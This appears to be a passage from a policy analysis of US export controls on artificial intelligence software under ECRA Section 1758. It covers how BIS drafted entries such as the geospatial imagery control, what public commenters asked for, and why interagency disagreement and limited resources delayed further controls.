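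The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have reduced the uncertainty by interpreting the entry in Part 770 of the Export Administration Regulations, which is for entries whose scope is not readily apparent and starts with an interpretation on bearings. For this class of entry, BIS could also have identified the software by model number, which would have removed nearly all doubt about what the entry covered. The four conditions look like the feature list of one product, which would fit the theory that BIS found the software in a company's classification request. The BIS table that gives the entry's end date, 6 January 2023, still has the original wording and single note.

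### Technique, application or quantity

The geospatial entry defined what it controlled by technique (a deep convolutional neural network) and by application (analysing geospatial imagery). Unlike most of the clear entries on the list, it did not use a measured quantity.

A definition based on technique is easy to write because engineers already have names for their methods, but those names go out of date quickly. If an entry covers programs that analyze photographs with a convolutional network, a developer can switch to a transformer, the design behind most large language models, and have a program that can do the same job without matching the entry. Broader wording, such as "neural networks", would close that gap but also cover phone cameras and spam filters. Hardware entries have had the same problem. In September 2024, BIS deleted the Commerce Control List's entry for "neural network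 integrated circuits" because its newer entry for AI chips had replaced it.

A definition based on application needs fewer revisions, because armies will want to find vehicles in satellite images whatever software they use. Sellers usually get around such a definition by offering a general product and letting the customer specialise it. The term "specially designed" is supposed to deal with this. BIS explains the test using entry 1A007, which covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage door opener also sends a coded signal that triggers another device, but the entry does not cover it because its range is short and its coding is simple. An explosives trigger, by contrast, has properties its developer gave it for that purpose.

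A general AI model can learn to describe satellite photographs from a large, mixed collection of images, even if nobody built it for military analysis. Cooley's *Commerce Zooms in on AI Software for Geospatial Imagery Analysis* (2020) read "specially designed" broadly in that year's control on geospatial imagery software, and warned that the phrase could sometimes catch software merely capable of use with deep convolutional neural networks. BIS guidance points to a narrower test for entries that name a particular function, as this one did. Cooley concluded that under either reading the answer depends on the facts of each product, including its other intended uses. An honest company could therefore misclassify its product, and a dishonest one could try to avoid the control by describing its product in general terms.

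Exporters can be most certain whether a definition covers their product when it uses a measured quantity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of "advanced" memory chips, for example, includes flash memory with 128 layers or more. The September 2024 rule covers refrigerators for quantum computers if they provide at least 600 microwatts of cooling power at 0.1 kelvin or below for more than 48 hours. Buyers and sellers already quote such figures, so exporters can look them up.

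Numerical thresholds also become outdated, though more predictably. As products improve, a fixed threshold catches more ordinary ones, so BIS has to keep adjusting it. A manufacturer can also design a product that falls just below the threshold. The number is usually a proxy for something else BIS cares about. With the refrigerators, BIS wanted to control work on larger quantum computers without restricting basic research. It chose cooling power as the measure because smaller systems are mostly used for research, but conceded that this distinction "is not clear-cut".

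In 2018, regulators had no obvious number to use in defining AI software. Accuracy depends on which pictures the tester chooses. Counting layers would have answered ArentFox Schiff's question about "deep" networks, but a programmer can remove a layer in minutes. BIS later found a usable measure for trained models, the amount of computing used to train them, and wrote it into its January 2025 rule on model weights.

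### Software that depends on a machine

One software entry on the Section 1758 list shows what AI lacked. In October 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added entry 2D352, for software that runs machines that build DNA and similar molecules. BIS had listed synthetic biology in 2018, but the agencies identified this software themselves. The public comments on biotechnology did not mention it, according to the BIS proposal of November 2020.

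The final rule in the Federal Register (2021) covers software that is designed for the synthesis machines in entry 2B352.j and can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. Those machines were already under export controls, as Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Expands Export Controls Related to Certain Life Sciences Software* explains. BIS could also specify the risk it feared, which was that someone could use the software to make a pathogen or toxin without having to obtain controlled organisms or genetic material.

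One commenter objected to "capable of" because an exporter might not know everything its software could do. BIS replied that limiting the entry to software designed for making pathogens would have made it far too narrow. The broad phrase was tolerable here because the entry applied only to software for a particular machine, which excluded nearly all other software. The same phrase in the geospatial entry could have covered many general image-training programs.

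Another commenter argued that Section 1758 refers only to "technology", which the EAR define separately from software, so BIS could not use it to control software. Under that reading, the section would cover the know-how behind an AI system but not the system itself. BIS rejected the argument, saying that "technologies" in the statute includes physical goods and software, as "critical technologies" does in the companion investment law.

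Image-analysis software runs on ordinary computers and has no dedicated machine like the DNA synthesiser. The nearest equivalent is the specialised chip that developers use to train large models, and manufacturers list the specifications of these chips in data sheets.

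## Judging whether a control would work, and what the public comments said

Even a clearly worded entry can do more harm than good. Section 1758 addresses that risk by requiring officials to "take into account" three factors: development abroad, harm to development at home, and effectiveness in limiting spread. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, an article in a Berkeley law journal, calls this a balancing test, but Congress set no weights or minimum score, so officials could control a technology even if all three factors weighed against doing so.

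### The three tests applied to AI

Whether a control would work depends on which part of AI it covers. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, divided AI software into two kinds. General-purpose software consists mainly of free libraries that programmers use to build and train models, and Flynn compared it to a machine shop where people make their own tools. Application-specific software is like one of those tools, which its maker has trained on a large set of examples to do a single narrow job, such as censoring messages.

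This division was already out of date by the end of 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model trained on a wide range of text from the internet, was a finished product like Flynn's tools. But it was as adaptable as the machine shop, because it could continue almost any passage a user typed, so people could use it for many jobs.

Foreign developers already had most of the general-purpose software. Researchers had published the main algorithms, many of them decades earlier, and American companies had posted the most popular libraries online for anyone to download. The United States still led the field, but not because it had basic code that others lacked.

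That lead is also hard to quantify. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University think tank that published Flynn's paper, had sent BIS its own comments a year earlier. CSET (2019) reported that American firms made 47% of the world's chipmaking equipment, but it gave no such figure for AI software. Free libraries have no sales to count, and although specialised programs do, their makers keep the code private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a foreign rival is as good.

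CSET argued that controls could harm American AI research, because companies funded the largest share of it and would have less to spend if exports fell. It expected the paperwork to burden small firms and start-ups most. It also warned that many researchers were committed to sharing their results and code, and would resent a government that stopped them. These harms are plausible, but CSET did not estimate how much revenue was at stake. The amount would depend heavily on the countries covered, since a licence requirement for China alone would reduce revenue much less than a worldwide one.

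Flynn identified another drawback of controlling free software. Companies give libraries away because outside developers improve them without pay, new employees already know how to use them, and the companies can sell related products. If a company had to check the nationality of everyone who downloaded a library, it would lose much of that benefit, and developers might switch to a foreign alternative.

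The doubts about whether a control would work start with how easy software is to copy. CSET thought that thieves and smugglers would get around a control, and that vague wording would make matters worse, because careful researchers would share less than the law allowed while unscrupulous ones exploited the ambiguity. Flynn pointed out that the owners of general-purpose libraries want them to spread, so they have little reason to police copying. Sellers of specialised programs do have a reason, since they charge for each copy. Palantir, a data analysis company, charged thousands of dollars per user. A control on a product like that would require the company to police copying, which it already wants to do.

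However, CSET judged controls by whether they would "stop" the spread of software, while Congress asked only how well they would limit it. A control that kept software from a rival's army for a year might be worth having, depending on the threat. Cremean, who doubts that most controls on AI software would work, notes that an adversary does not need the most advanced AI to do damage, just as a bomb-maker can use ordinary fertiliser. Delay would do little against an attacker for whom last year's software was good enough, but it would matter more for a system that only a few companies could build.

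### Foreign staff and the deemed export rule

Because of the deemed export rule, a control on AI know-how would also apply inside American laboratories. A company laboratory where 200 researchers share one code repository might have 50 on work visas, 15 of them Chinese citizens. If BIS listed a training method and required licences only for embargoed countries, the normal legal minimum, the laboratory would need a licence for each of the 15. If BIS required licences for every country except Canada, as it did for the geospatial software, the laboratory would need one for nearly all 50.

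Until the licences arrived, the laboratory would have to keep those researchers away from the controlled code, which Intevac failed to do with its Russian engineer. Hiding a training method that most of the staff use every day would be much harder than locking away a factory's drawings for one product.

CSET told BIS that more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants, including many of the world's top AI researchers. That figure overstates how many people would need licences, because it includes naturalised citizens and green card holders, whom the rule does not affect, and people from countries that a control might not cover. But a control could also drive away people who did not need a licence, because, as CSET noted, many American-born researchers value the chance to work with the best foreign ones.

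Google asked BIS to exempt deemed exports from any new control because of the effect on recruiting and keeping staff, according to *Defining “Emerging Technologies”*, in which the Covington & Burling lawyers Lichtenbaum, Ban and Johnson reviewed the public comments. BIS had the power to agree, since Section 1758 lets Commerce write exceptions to its licence requirements. The National Venture Capital Association also told BIS that licensing would be "a tremendous burden" for start-ups that hire from abroad, as Schwarber (2019) reported in *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for ‘Emerging Technologies’*.

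### What publication does to a control

The EAR's exclusion of published material is broad. Under section 734.7, information or software counts as published once its owner makes it available to the public without restricting how people pass it on, for example by posting it on a public website or presenting it at an open conference. A company that posts its training code on a public site therefore needs no licence for a reader in Beijing to download it, even if an entry on the Commerce Control List describes that code exactly. Section 734.8 also excludes fundamental research, meaning work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions.

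AI researchers publish a great deal, which weakens the case for a control on all three tests. Once an American laboratory posts a method, foreign developers have it too. Open exchange also helps American companies make progress, so restricting it would do harm at home. Under the current rules, a control could limit the spread only of what a company had kept to itself.

The exclusion also creates an awkward incentive to publish controlled methods, because a laboratory would no longer need licences for its foreign staff to work on a method it had published. Few companies would give away something valuable to avoid paperwork, but some might publish a less valuable method that they would otherwise have kept private.

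The same exclusion weakens part of the case against controls. Flynn warned that a control on general-purpose software would leave American researchers mailing encyclopedias to each other while the rest of the world used Wikipedia. That would happen only if BIS also brought published software under the EAR. BIS could do this by regulation, as it has long done for some published encryption software and did in 2020 for computer files that tell a machine how to make a gun.

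BIS showed no interest in expanding its authority over AI. Its 2018 notice ruled out controls on fundamental research. When BIS asked about foundational technologies two years later, ArentFox Schiff's *Commerce Launches Rulemaking Process on Foundational Technologies* noted that the agency was not trying to extend its jurisdiction to items outside the EAR.

The statute bars BIS from controlling informational materials, and BIS cannot remove that bar. Section 1758(b)(4)(A), in the U.S. Code's *Requirements to Identify and Control the Export of Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, refers to 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), which protects trade in "information or informational materials" in any format, including publications, films, photographs and news feeds.

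A research paper clearly qualifies. Source code is less certain, and model weights are less certain still, because the examples include neither and the provision makes exceptions for some items under older export controls. In 2020 federal judges relied on the same protection when they blocked Commerce's ban on the video app TikTok, so a company would have some basis for challenging a control on published AI. But the bar applies only to Section 1758 controls, so BIS might avoid it by using another part of ECRA.

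### Who commented on the 2018 notice

BIS received 246 comments on the November 2018 notice before the comment period closed, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Issues Long Awaited Request for Public Comment on Foundational Technologies* (2020). They came from technology, aerospace, car and biotechnology companies, and from trade associations, universities, scientific societies and think tanks.

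Lichtenbaum and colleagues, one of whom had run export administration at Commerce, reviewed more than 230 of the comments and found that commenters often asked BIS to leave out mature technologies, interpret "essential to national security" strictly, and avoid controlling what foreign firms already sold or acting without allies. Amazon told BIS that AI was one of five categories in the notice that were "not emerging" but the product of decades of development. Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, described AI as a "general purpose" technology with uses in nearly every part of the economy.

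Not all companies opposed new controls. According to Schwarber, IBM said it had argued for controls on a "narrow list" of emerging technologies, but it wanted BIS to concentrate on specific, non-commercial applications.

The number of comments on each side is a poor guide to who was right. A company that might lose sales has a good reason to write to BIS. Officials who know how a foreign army might use a technology can make their case inside the government, often with classified evidence, without posting a public comment. Commenters were well placed to describe foreign competitors' products and the harm to American industry, but most knew much less about the threat.

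### What the critics asked for

The Center for Data Innovation (2018), a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, urged Commerce to exclude AI and machine learning from export controls altogether. It argued that most uses of AI would be civilian, that foreign firms would fill any gap American companies left, and that much of the technology on BIS's list was old. Companies had used expert systems since at least the 1980s, and the first public demonstration of machine translation took place in 1954. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2019) made the same point about age in its comments.

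This evidence is a stronger argument against controlling BIS's broad categories than against a narrower control. A new translation method may be sensitive even though machine translation is old. A technology with mostly civilian uses can also be controlled, because dual-use controls cover products with both civilian and military uses.

CSET's director, Jason Matheny, told BIS that listing all the algorithms, models, weights and data sets that make up AI software was impractical, and that controls on them would probably backfire. But he made an exception for technologies that authoritarian governments could easily misuse. CSET supported controls on specific AI products for police and intelligence agencies, and restrictions on particular customers of censorship and mass surveillance tools. It thought AI researchers might welcome these measures, since many cared about human rights.

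The five university associations that wrote through Council on Governmental Relations (2019) wanted BIS to adopt a definition. Under it, BIS could call a technology "emerging" only if all of the following were true:

- developers required it to build specific and identifiable weapons, intelligence tools or terrorist applications;
- it would give the United States a specific military or intelligence advantage;
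- nobody was selling or developing it abroad;
- no existing multilateral control covered it.

The definition also barred any unilateral control that would harm American research on the technology or fail to stop countries of concern from getting comparable technology. The definition applied to BIS's decisions, so exporters would not have had to work out whether their products counted as emerging technologies.

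These standards are much stricter than ECRA, though the associations described them as no more than a distillation of it. Congress told the agencies to consider foreign development and harm to American research, and the associations would have made either one enough to prevent a control. In its 2018 notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had asked about technologies that had potential military uses or could give the United States an advantage. The associations required both, and wanted the military uses to be specific rather than potential. No item on BIS's AI list could have met the condition about foreign development, because researchers abroad were working on all of them.

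They also gave more practical advice on wording, asking BIS to use precise technical parameters and to avoid the phrase "capable for use with", which can cover harmless products that happen to work with sensitive ones. They suggested limiting controls to particular countries. They supported all of this with their reading of the law and their experience running open laboratories, and gave no figures.

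Trade associations concentrated on procedure. Internet Association's *Comments on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019) asked BIS to publish at least one detailed proposal, including the proposed ECCNs, and to allow at least 90 days for comment before any interim or final rule. It asked for a second proposal if the first caused significant concern. Two 90-day rounds would have taken about six months, plus the time BIS needed to read the comments and redraft. The group also wanted a confidential channel for submitting information, because a company can't always prove what its foreign rivals sell without revealing its own business information.

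The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, made a similar argument based on the statute. It supported the search for emerging technologies as long as the search met the standards in ECRA (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2019). According to Lichtenbaum and colleagues, it also asked for a way for exporters to request changes to controls that did not meet those standards.

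### Microsoft and OpenAI's alternative

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) August 2020 notice on foundational technologies gave AI companies a second chance to comment. BIS (2020) said it would consider items not on the Commerce Control List as well as lightly controlled ones, so AI software was within the notice's scope. According to the Association of American Universities (AAU), the university associations again asked BIS to do the minimum necessary and to aim controls at the countries that posed a specific risk.

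Microsoft and OpenAI filed a joint submission in November 2020. OpenAI had also sent its own comments on the 2018 notice. In a post about the joint submission, Microsoft (2020) argued that controls based only on a product's performance could not separate good uses from bad ones. Police can use the same facial recognition software to find a missing child or a dissident. Measurable thresholds make an entry easy to apply because an exporter can look up how accurate a program is, but the exporter can't tell from that figure what the customer plans to do with it.

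The companies therefore wanted the government to decide who could use a sensitive technology and for what purpose, and developers to build those limits into the technology. The software would verify the user's identity and check the use against the rules. A digital tag would apply the same limits to anything the customer built from the software. Chips could block unauthorised code, much as game consoles block cheating. AI systems such as GPT-3 could help spot prohibited users and learn from their attempts.

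This approach suits a model that a company runs on its own servers, because each request passes through the company's computers. It is much less effective for software that the customer holds, since a skilled user may be able to remove the checks, and it does almost nothing for published code. It also favours companies that sell access to technology over the internet, as Microsoft does. Even so, the proposal offered BIS a way to restrict an AI system's uses without having to define AI. Controls on users and uses depend on customer information that exporters often struggle to obtain, as Microsoft noted, and the proposal addressed that problem.

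### The case for controls

James Lewis, a senior vice president at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued for stronger controls in the center's *Comments to the Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*. He thought the existing system still reflected the Cold War, when officials set thresholds by asking how advanced a technology was, how close the Soviet Union was to matching it, and whether it was already widely available. Lewis wanted them to ask instead whether the United States wanted China to have a technology, and whether trying to stop the transfer would do more harm than good to American capabilities.

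He agreed with the critics that nobody could yet set sensible thresholds for many emerging technologies, including some whose military use was still unknown. But he thought BIS should act anyway, because waiting for a precise definition would let those technologies go to China in the meantime. He proposed a "catch-all" control, which applies to a broad range of products when they are for particular uses or customers. BIS would aim it at China and publish a list of military and security organisations there that could not receive the technology. Companies could still sell to Chinese civilian customers.

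A list of names would avoid much of the vagueness that Hirschhorn, the former head of BIS, objected to. If a customer was on the list, an exporter would not need to know whether a program counted as AI. The exporter would still have to find out whether an unlisted buyer was acting for a listed one, and Lewis admitted it was hard to determine the background of Chinese companies.

Lewis wanted to control know-how, intellectual property and production equipment, but generally not finished commercial products. He cited Kuka, a German robotics company that a Chinese firm had bought. He thought the sale of the company gave China technology it had been unable to get before, while selling Kuka's robots to ordinary factories posed much less risk. He also wanted the government to review every joint venture between a Chinese firm and a developer of emerging technology. He suggested starting with a small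 group of allies, perhaps five or six countries for AI, without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement.

But Lewis would have left much of AI uncontrolled. He considered the AI of the time closer to fundamental research, and he wanted to keep open-source software free of controls. He thought the United States gained more than it lost from Chinese students and engineers, and that company security and counter-espionage would prevent theft better than export controls. He therefore differed less from CSET than it seems. Both would have let most AI software circulate and restricted some customers, but Lewis was more worried about private transfers of know-how to Chinese firms and more willing to act before anyone had identified a specific misuse.

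Flynn agreed that controls on specialised AI programs were appropriate but thought that the existing rules already covered them. The Commerce Control List includes software specially designed for controlled equipment and has entries for crime control products. But in January 2020, a month before Flynn's paper came out, BIS had put the geospatial software in a class reserved for items that match no existing entry, so the old rules had missed at least one specialised program that officials wanted to control.

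Proposals for a catch-all continued after the comment period. Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce official, later proposed using BIS's existing catch-all controls for AI, including large language models such as GPT-4, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Catch-All Rules as Solution to AI Export Controls*. They were concerned with its use in weapons development and on the battlefield. Cremean also thought BIS might be able to rely on these controls. BIS would not have to define AI to use them, but they would not cover published software, which is outside the EAR, or make it easier for exporters to learn what their customers were doing.

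### Whether the comments changed the result

The clearest sign that the comments influenced BIS would be a proposed AI control that it narrowed or withdrew after objections. BIS explains such changes when it publishes a final rule. A statement from officials that the comments persuaded them, or a later entry that used a commenter's wording, would also be strong evidence.

The record contains little about whether a control on AI would work or what the public comments said. BIS expected its 2018 notice to lead to proposed rules with new ECCNs, and Lichtenbaum and colleagues predicted a first proposal around the end of that summer. None came for AI, so there is no draft to compare with a final rule. The law firm Duane Morris (2020) told clients that BIS was still reviewing the comments more than a year and a half after the comment period closed.

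By then BIS had already issued its geospatial software control, outside that review. The table lists some of the main requests and what happened later.

| Request | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude AI entirely | Center for Data Innovation | BIS controlled one kind of image-analysis software from 2020 to 2023 |
| Publish a detailed proposal and allow 90 days for comment | Internet Association | The control took effect on the day BIS published it |
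| Exempt deemed exports | Google | The control applied to foreign staff who saw the source code |
| Limit controls to particular countries | Council on Governmental Relations | The control covered every country except Canada |
| Control AI tools for surveillance | CSET | BIS proposed controls on facial recognition in 2024 but had not made them final by mid-2026 |

BIS did almost the opposite of what industry had asked on procedure. The entry's scope was narrow, as commenters wanted, but if BIS wrote it around a single product, the comments may not have been the reason. Commenters also praised limits in the 2018 notice, such as the one on fundamental research, but BIS had set those before anyone commented.

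BIS was willing to overrule commenters when it had a specific risk in mind. In its 2021 rule on software for DNA synthesis machines, it kept the words "capable of" despite an objection similar to the one the university associations had raised in 2019. This suggests industry opposition alone would not have stopped a well-supported AI control.

The comments may still have discouraged officials from drafting a broad AI control, an effect that would not appear in published rules. Almost every large technology company had told BIS that such a control would hurt American research, so officials would have expected opposition. The evidence is consistent with that explanation, but also with a simpler one, that the agencies never agreed on an AI technology they wanted to control.

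Ideas from the comments could also have reached policymakers by other routes. Matheny, who signed CSET's letter, took a White House post on technology and national security in 2021. By then, the government was paying more attention to the hardware that AI depends on.

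## Getting the agencies to agree and to act

Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, said in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on U.S.-China Relations in 2021* (2021) that Commerce cannot change an export regulation until the Departments of Defense, State and Energy agree. Any one of the four departments can therefore stop a proposed control on an AI technology.

At its September 2021 hearing, the commission heard from BIS's acting head, as well as from one of the bureau's sharpest critics and one of its best-informed defenders.

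### Who has a say

Jeremy Pelter, then the acting head of BIS, said in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2021) that BIS and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, had set up working groups for certain categories of technology. The groups included the four departments, along with agencies that fund or carry out the relevant research. Pelter said the work was slow partly because it required those research agencies, many of which had little experience with export controls.

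The departments have different jobs and therefore different concerns. Defense knows which technologies matter in weapons. State has to persuade allies to accept any new control. Energy's main concern in export control is nuclear technology. BIS writes the rules and answers exporters' questions, so its staff hear the most about lost sales and unclear wording. The intelligence agencies supply information about threats, but Wolf did not include them among the departments whose agreement Commerce needs. Pelter declined to discuss the groups' deliberations, so outsiders know these general concerns but not what any department wanted for AI.

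David Hanke, who helped draft the 2018 investment law as a Senate aide, thinks the choice of Commerce shaped the result. In the Senate's version of the law, CFIUS would have decided which extra technologies were essential to national security. Hanke (2021) wrote in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that House negotiators moved the decision to Commerce after a burst of late lobbying by companies that wanted to share technology with China. He wrote that those companies were more comfortable with Commerce, which had been "far less concerned" about know-how reaching China. Hanke was on the losing side of that negotiation, which may have colored his account of the other side's motives. Still, his account explains why Congress gave the search for sensitive technologies to a department that also has to look after exporters.

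Congress also wanted outside experts involved. It told Commerce to have an existing advisory committee look for emerging technologies, and said that at least half the members should hold security clearances so that they could see the classified evidence. According to *Unfinished Business*, a staff report for the commission (Rafaelof 2021), Commerce began recruiting in August 2018 and chose 19 people from industry and universities, but they did not meet under the new mandate until May 2020. Congress had asked for a meeting every 120 days, so they could have met five times by then. They met twice more by June 2021, and Rafaelof found no conclusions or follow-up from any of the meetings.

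### No deadline and no tie-breaker

Section 1758 of ECRA sets no deadline for identifying a first technology, or even for asking the public about one. Congress did set a deadline in the next section, which told the same four departments to review the licence requirements for countries under a US arms embargo and told Commerce to put the results into effect within 270 days, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. The only recurring deadline in Section 1758 is for the reports on "actions taken" that Commerce must send to Congress and CFIUS every 180 days, and Commerce can meet it by reporting that it has done very little.

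A deadline might not have sped up the search for emerging technologies. The embargo review was due in May 2019, but Rafaelof found that BIS was still working on it in 2020 and had never directly confirmed that it was finished. A plan to help small exporters, due in December 2018, was nine months late. Still, a deadline would have let Congress say that BIS was late. Without one, critics could only call the search slow, and BIS could reply that the work was ongoing, as Congress had described it.

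Congress also provided no way to settle disagreements about what to control. It did provide one for licence applications, by adopting the procedure in Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton issued in 1995. When departments disagree about an application, a committee chaired by Commerce decides. A department that objects can appeal to a board of assistant secretaries, then to the Cabinet secretaries, and finally to the President. Under the order, the dispute must end or reach the President within 90 days.

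Section 1758 has no such procedure for escalating disputes over which technologies to list. Elsewhere in ECRA, Congress told the departments to approve "an interagency procedure" for amending the control list, but it did not describe one. It added a nonbinding "sense of Congress" that officials should run export controls in line with the 1995 order's licensing procedures. Both provisions appear in the U.S. Code (2021). Officials could have adopted the licensing procedure for listing decisions, but they were not required to. The President leads the process and could settle any dispute, but no rule specifies when a dispute must reach the President.

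The difference matters because an exporter can't ship while departments argue over a licence, and so has every reason to complain, but companies can keep exporting a technology while departments argue over whether to list it. Since companies have little reason to complain about a delay in listing, the pressure to decide has to come from within the executive branch or from Congress.

Hanke also reported that some members of Congress objected to the licensing process because Commerce, as chair of the first committee, could overrule the other three departments and grant a licence. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted down an amendment on the subject in 2021. Commerce can approve an export over Defense's objection, at least until Defense appeals, but Defense cannot get a technology listed if Commerce objects.

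### What is on record about the delay

Nobody at the hearing described a fight between departments over AI. Pelter told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that his relations with the other departments were "outstanding" but could be adversarial when they needed to be. He blamed some of the slowness on the pandemic, because officials who had once settled differences in a hallway now had to use video calls. He also said laws, regulations and incompatible computer systems sometimes kept one department from seeing another's data.

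The pandemic cannot explain the lack of AI controls in 2019. The comment period on the 2018 notice closed that January, more than a year before the pandemic closed offices. By the end of 2019, BIS had issued one set of Section 1758 controls, none of them on AI.

Surveillance policy is the clearest sign that the departments were out of step. BIS named faceprint and voiceprint technology in its 2018 notice, and in July 2020 it asked the public about controls on surveillance systems. Two months later, with no new control in place, the State Department published guidance on how American companies could avoid selling surveillance tools to governments that abuse human rights. Rafaelof took this as evidence that the government recognised a danger but did not act on it consistently. But the departments may just have divided the work as usual, with State offering advice while Commerce worked on a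 rule.

Disagreement about how broad the controls should be was mostly between BIS and Congress. Commissioner Michael Wessel, a former House aide who had worked on investment legislation, said Congress had wanted a list to guide investors and companies. He feared that BIS had deliberately slowed down by waiting for allies. Pelter answered that there was "absolutely no policy for BIS to move slow". Commissioner Derek Scissors asked when BIS would act on foundational technologies, for which it had requested comments but issued no controls in three years. Pelter would not give a date, but said the subject was a "blinking, bright light" on his radar.

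The lack of results is the only basis for inferring that one department proposed an AI control and another blocked it, and Wolf offered some evidence against that inference. He had created the temporary 0Y521 class in 2012 so that the government could act quickly, and he told the commission that in his time BIS never refused a Defense request to use it. He left in 2017 and could not vouch for later years. But if BIS remained as willing, the single AI entry it issued in that class suggests that Defense rarely asked.

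### Staff, leadership and competing work

BIS had a lot of other work. By September 2021 it had about 420 Chinese organisations on its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. It had extended its rules to some foreign-made products bound for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and had written new restrictions on sales to military and intelligence users in China. It had also taken over control of certain firearms from the State Department. In the first seven months of 2021 its staff answered more than 16,000 telephone calls from exporters.

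No official at the hearing said that the Huawei rules had delayed the search for emerging technologies. Pelter presented the China rules as a partial substitute for that search. He argued that many older technologies no longer needed a licence, and that a rule restricting them only for Chinese military users did much of what Congress wanted from controls on foundational technologies. This argument is reasonable for old chips and machine tools but weaker for AI, because a company or university abroad may use a program long before anyone can connect it to an army.

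The evidence on staffing is stronger. Rafaelof noted that BIS had asked for five more posts in its 2021 budget to help identify emerging and foundational technologies. That is a small number for 14 categories ranging from hypersonic flight to brain-computer interfaces. Wolf told the commission that the export control agencies were "frankly, overwhelmed", that hiring someone into government took about a year, and that the system lacked experts in commercial fields such as AI. Its engineers could trace every critical part of a stealth aircraft, but their expertise was in weapons. He recommended letting the agencies hire specialists directly, as Congress had already allowed CFIUS to do.

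CFIUS is a useful comparison because Congress gave it new duties on the same day in 2018. The Treasury Department, which chairs it, started a pilot programme within 60 days and had final regulations in force by February 2020. Treasury expanded its CFIUS staff more than fivefold, according to a former official whom Hanke quoted. Money and a clear lead agency probably helped. Treasury's task was also easier, because it had to write procedures for reviewing investments, while BIS had to decide which technologies were dangerous.

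BIS also lacked a permanent leader while it waited for the Senate to confirm a nominee. Pelter, the acting head, had a background in government administration and told the commission that he relied heavily on his staff for technical knowledge. An acting head can sign rules but may find it harder to win an argument with a Cabinet department or to commit the bureau to a controversial rule, though no witness said this had happened.

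In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Wolf (2021) said "the biggest problem" was that nobody had a vision of what the government wanted to control beyond weapons and the things needed to make them. He thought this mattered more than a lack of resources. He compared the task with controlling missiles. Engineers can take a missile apart and list the components and software that only a missile needs, and the government can control those. Artificial intelligence cannot be taken apart in this way, because much of it is know-how that people around the world develop with widely available tools, so officials first have to say what they are afraid of.

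Wolf had seen a clear statement of purpose work. Early in the Obama administration, Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave a speech on the aims of export control reform, and for seven years officials from different departments went back to it when they were unsure whether they were on track. Wolf thought the Trump administration had never produced an equivalent for China and commercial technology, and that the Biden administration probably had not either. If he was right, the four departments were trying to agree on controls without first agreeing on what the controls were for.

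### Critics and defenders

By 2021 members of Congress had been complaining for two years. The Senate Banking Committee's *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020) records a July 2019 hearing, eleven months after ECRA passed, at which no one from the administration testified. Senator Jon Tester objected that the committee could not oversee a law without questioning the people carrying it out. Eric Hirschhorn, the former head of BIS, asked the senators to give the law time to work and BIS the resources to do its job.

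The commission's staff report of June 2021 was the most detailed criticism. In it, Rafaelof accused Commerce of failing in its responsibilities, suggested that Congress might ask the department's inspector general to investigate the delay, and questioned whether Commerce was the right department for the job. She argued that because of the delay, companies kept exporting technologies that BIS might later control, and CFIUS did not know which investments to look for.

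The report undercounted BIS's controls. It described the chemical and biological controls of June 2020 as the first set of emerging technologies, although BIS had controlled five others in May 2019, and it left out six more from October 2020. Pelter complained of "misunderstandings" and gave the total as 37 technologies, 36 of which allied groups had also agreed to control. His total has the same weakness as BIS's later count of 47, since 24 of the items were the precursor chemicals. The geospatial software was the only item that allies had not agreed to control, and neither side's count included any other AI control.

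Scissors asked Pelter what measure Congress should use if BIS did not want to be judged by the 37 technologies or the 14 categories. Pelter said that no number would work, and that BIS acted when it could identify a technology, explain the risk, support the explanation with facts and get the other departments to agree. That describes a careful process, but outsiders cannot use it to check whether BIS follows one.

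Wolf took a similar view for a different reason. Until the government defined national security for this purpose, he wrote, nobody could know whether BIS was moving "too slow, too fast, or just right". He urged Congress to be patient and to keep watching. But he said he did not know why BIS had taken two years just to ask for comments on foundational technologies.

Much of the quarrel was about what BIS was supposed to produce. Hanke said the investment law's drafters had expected lists of emerging and foundational technologies, which CFIUS could use to decide what to review. BIS intended to add narrow entries to the Commerce Control List one at a time, as it always had. Wolf correctly noted that the wording of Section 1758 does not require a separate list. Hanke's evidence about the drafters' intent is also good, because he was one of them. Narrow entries suit exporters, who need to know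 exactly what requires a licence, but they are much less useful to CFIUS, because a start-up may attract foreign investors years before its product is definite enough for such an entry.

The delay could harm reviews of minority investments, but not of foreign takeovers. CFIUS can review a foreign takeover of an American company whatever the company makes. For a minority stake in a technology company, its powers depend largely on whether the company works with a listed technology. Hanke imagined a Chinese state-owned enterprise buying 10% of a Silicon Valley machine learning company, with a seat on the board. CFIUS could not review that deal as long as no export control covered the company's technology.

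Other lawyers thought the danger was exaggerated. Scott Flicker of the law firm Paul Hastings said "I don't really buy it that much" in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS's ECRA Delay Not Significantly Hampering CFIUS Efforts, Lawyers Say*. Chris Stagg, a former State Department official, called the effect "minimal". Both had seen CFIUS pursue deals that nobody had reported to it, and Stagg said its staff were checking press releases and company websites.

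But Flicker made an exception for some minority investments, including those in AI and advanced biotechnology, where a formal listing would let CFIUS see more. He therefore agreed with Hanke about AI but not about how much the rest mattered. The size of the gap is uncertain. Rafaelof cited an estimate that foreign investors put just over $17 billion into American AI start-ups in 2019 and 2020, but that figure includes investors from friendly countries as well as from China.

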